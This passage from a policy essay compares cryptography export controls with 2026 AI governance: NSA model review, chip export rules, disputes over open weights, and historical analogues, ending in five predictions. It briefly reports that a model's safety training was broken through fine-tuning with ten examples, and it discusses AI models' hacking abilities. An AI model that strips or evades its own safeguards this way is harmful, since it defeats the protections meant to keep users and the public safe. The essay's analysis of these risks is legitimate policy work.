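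| Few objections | About two papers in 46 | Unknown | At least three interventions in 2026 |

Researchers who submit papers are only part of the AI field. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from other people's models.

There are few enough frontier AI companies for officials to deal with them individually, and the government has been doing so. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing.

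The government completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered. By contrast, the rules of the 1981 scheme for cryptographers were published.

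The NSA again has a central role. In *Locked Down*, an essay on state control of AI, Leicht says the order gives the agency the job of defining which models the government should review. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging whether a model can break into computers. But AI companies also worry about models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the agency's experience with ciphers is little help in judging that. The NSA also knew more about cryptography in 1982 than almost anyone it was reviewing, whereas AI companies in 2026 probably know more about their models than any official does.

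Officials have also objected much more often than the NSA did in 1982. Leicht reports that, besides issuing the June export order, the government stopped Anthropic from widening access to a restricted programme called Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold off releasing its GPT-5.6 models. Three interventions are a lot when companies release only a few such models a year. Cryptographers were also free to ignore the NSA's objections.

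AI companies may not have that freedom for long. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

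The bill's sixty-day limit matches the longest delay that Leonard Adleman's grant let the government impose on a paper in 1980. This is an improvement on ITAR, which set no deadline. But the bill is close to the compulsory review that George Davida feared in 1981, so he may turn out to be right about AI even though he was wrong about cryptography.

### Ideas, code and weights

A programmer who understood Diffie and Hellman's paper could implement their discovery on an ordinary computer. PGP was even easier to copy because it was already code. The weights of an AI model are as easy to copy as code, but nobody can get them from a paper. Unless someone steals or publishes the weights, anyone else who wants an equivalent model has to pay to train one.

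*Sovereign by necessity* cites estimates that the cost of the final training run for a leading AI model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Most imitators can't afford the training at first, but it becomes cheaper as algorithms improve. If the computing needed halves every eight months or so, as an estimate in the same paper suggests, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper.

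The leading company can stay ahead by spending more each year, but it can't stop others from eventually reaching its current level. How useful secrecy is therefore depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, a permanent one-year lead is a success. But if a model at today's level would let a small group cause a catastrophe, keeping it secret only gives people time to prepare.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can remove a model's safeguards with further training once its weights are published. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service for customising models to break a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Keeping the weights private is therefore not a complete defence.

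### Scarce chips

Cryptography and AI differ most in the hardware they need. PGP ran on a home computer, but leading AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

American officials have therefore concentrated on chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department's November 2026 regulation requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows a data centre will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If a data centre that already has the chips later takes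 on such a customer, its owner may also need permission.

The government could never have applied such a rule to encryption. It would have had to control every personal computer.

Smugglers evade chip controls, but the known quantities are small compared with what a frontier developer needs. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the Justice Department broke it up. That sum would pay for at most about a twentieth of a 100,000-chip cluster. There are surely other networks. More awkwardly for supporters of the controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on the chips it could buy.

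Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, and small open-weight models work on ordinary computers. The full GPT-2, for example, needs only about three gigabytes. The largest models are still too big for them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so storing it would take 1.4 terabytes even at only four bits per parameter. Most people would have to rent computers to use it, which gives governments a place to intervene.

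### Companies on both sides

Nearly all the large computer companies opposed the encryption controls in the 1990s, whereas AI companies disagree with each other. In July 2026 officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, partly in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies that wanted to keep access to open models. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others published a joint statement defending open weights. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that more than 230 other companies and organisations backed the statement.

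Microsoft and IBM had campaigned against the Clipper chip too. But this time, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case about Chinese models in Washington that same week. Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights. Both companies sell access to closed models, so free competing models cost them money, whereas few American software companies in 1996 would have gained from keeping encryption weak.

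The split makes it politically easier to control open models than it was to control encryption. But the split could close if the government restricted closed models too often. The companies that sell them earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and defending foreign sales helped unite companies in the 1990s.

Tech Policy Press agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but rejects their claim that developers of these models should be exempt from reducing risks. This seems right. The encryption controls mostly pushed companies to weaken their products. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it is a much smaller demand, though it's useful only if the developer is willing to withhold the model when the results are bad.

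### Does wide release protect people or arm attackers?

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and AI models can protect people too. Google reported that in July 2025 its AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and engineers fixed it before attackers exploited it. *Sovereign by necessity* stresses that the AI attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

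Attackers can use the same abilities. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. At that time, no public model could complete the attack. By July, the strongest closed models could usually complete a similar one.

The companies' July statement argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. That is true of a bank with a large security team, but a small hospital with old software may not be able to install fixes as fast as attackers find flaws, even with the same model. Whether releasing a model helps on balance therefore depends a lot on how quickly people repair their systems and whether defenders get the model first.

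The case for open release looks weaker in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. Cryptography offers no precedent for this problem.

### Will AI controls fail the same way?

*Sovereign by necessity* treats the encryption controls as a failure that policymakers could repeat with open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims and do serious harm, and should keep open models available so that defensive tools can spread. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

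This reading is convincing about models that developers have already published. It leaves out too much as a history of the 1990s, because the controls achieved some of the delay officials wanted. Whether a delay counts as a failure depends on its drawbacks and on how people use the time.

*Sovereign by necessity* draws a better argument from satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many of the European countries were close American allies. A country that fears losing access to American AI has a similar reason to look elsewhere. But the paper finds that only the United States and China are on a credible path to building independent frontier models. Most other countries would have to turn to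 open-weight models, which are often Chinese, so American controls meant to hold China back could end up helping it.

Khawam (2026) takes a middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if officials apply them at the right points.

### Was cryptography the exception?

Leicht thinks states usually gain control of powerful technologies, and that the cryptography disputes were a rare failure because ciphers were so hard to control. AI, by contrast, depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill, and the government needs the AI companies to succeed. Leicht expects the companies to accept a great deal of official control, and thinks the government could later use AI itself to watch for anyone trying to catch up. He dislikes this prospect, and wants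 Congress and independent testers to limit the power that such control would give the intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's quick compliance with the June order is the best evidence for this view.

The argument is much weaker outside the United States, because American officials can't order a Chinese company to keep its weights private. Leicht answers that they can control chips and use advanced AI to monitor what others do with them, but nobody has yet shown that such monitoring works on a large scale. His account may therefore describe how the American government takes control of American companies while similar models from other countries continue to circulate.

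### Looking beyond cryptography

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that none is a perfect match, and that the best model depends on what AI turns out to be like:

- If AI is very dangerous, needs scarce resources and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear controls offer the most useful lessons.
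- If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer favours the approach of genetic engineering, in which scientists agreed on limits with help from trusted institutions. He warns against aggressive controls like those on encryption.

The genetic engineering example supports Wallerstein's point about small fields. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. A 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause did not lead to a similar halt, and Vermeer notes that many of its signatories ignored it. The biologists were a small community worried about specific accidents, while people in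 AI still disagreed about what the danger was.

Vermeer is less reliable on the cryptography case. He credits the early success of the controls to a consensus between academics and the government, but the academics accepted the NSA's warnings only as a working hypothesis, and Davida rejected the result. He also writes that the NSA warned the IEEE in 1977, although the Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone.

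His main conclusion holds despite these mistakes. In 2026 AI fits two of his descriptions, because training a frontier model takes equipment that governments can monitor, while copying a published model is cheap. Whether people favor the nuclear comparison or the one with PGP will depend on which of these two facts they focus on.

### Five predictions

The cases support some predictions about AI, with varying confidence.

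1. **No government will get a strong open-weight model out of circulation after its developer has published it.** PGP and the rebuilt GPT-2 are the closest precedents, and the hydrogen bomb article points the same way. The weak point is size. PGP fitted on a disk, whereas a model like Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive chips, so governments could put pressure on the companies that host it. The prediction is wrong if a government bans such a model and, a year later, people abroad can neither download it nor rent access to it.

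2. **Open-weight models will match the hacking ability of mid-2026 closed models by the end of 2027.** This relies more on the recent lag of six to eight months between Chinese and American models than on cryptography, where secret discoveries stayed ahead for anything from three months to sixteen years. It assumes that Chinese companies keep publishing, which their government could stop at any time. The tests of July 2026 provide a yardstick. If no open-weight model can fully exploit about 20 of the same 41 browser flaws and complete the simulated network attack in six attempts out of ten by then, secrecy has worked better than expected.

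3. **American controls on chips will outlast American controls on who may use a model.** Officials found it easier to guard bomb material than bomb physics, and the June order on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The regulation of November 2026 tightened the rules on chips and formally ended the one that had covered closed weights. Better algorithms are the main threat to this prediction, because controls on chips matter less as training needs fewer of them. It fails if Washington stops requiring licences to send its most advanced chips to China while it still restricts foreigners' use of American models.

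4. **Leading American AI companies will bargain with the government and will not defy it.** IBM did so in the 1970s, software companies mostly did in the 1990s, and Anthropic did in June 2026. But the software companies also lobbied until the controls collapsed, and AI companies might do the same if they began to lose foreign customers. One of them releasing a model over a written government objection, or fighting an order through to a final court ruling, before the end of 2028 would count against this.

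5. **The government will review AI models before release but will not review most university papers.** Voluntary review worked for a very small field, and the Constitution makes a compulsory version difficult. The usual objection, that there are too many papers to read, may not last, because an agency could have an AI system read them all and pass only the worrying ones to officials. If by the end of 2029 an agency is screening even a tenth of unclassified university papers on AI before publication, the prediction has failed.
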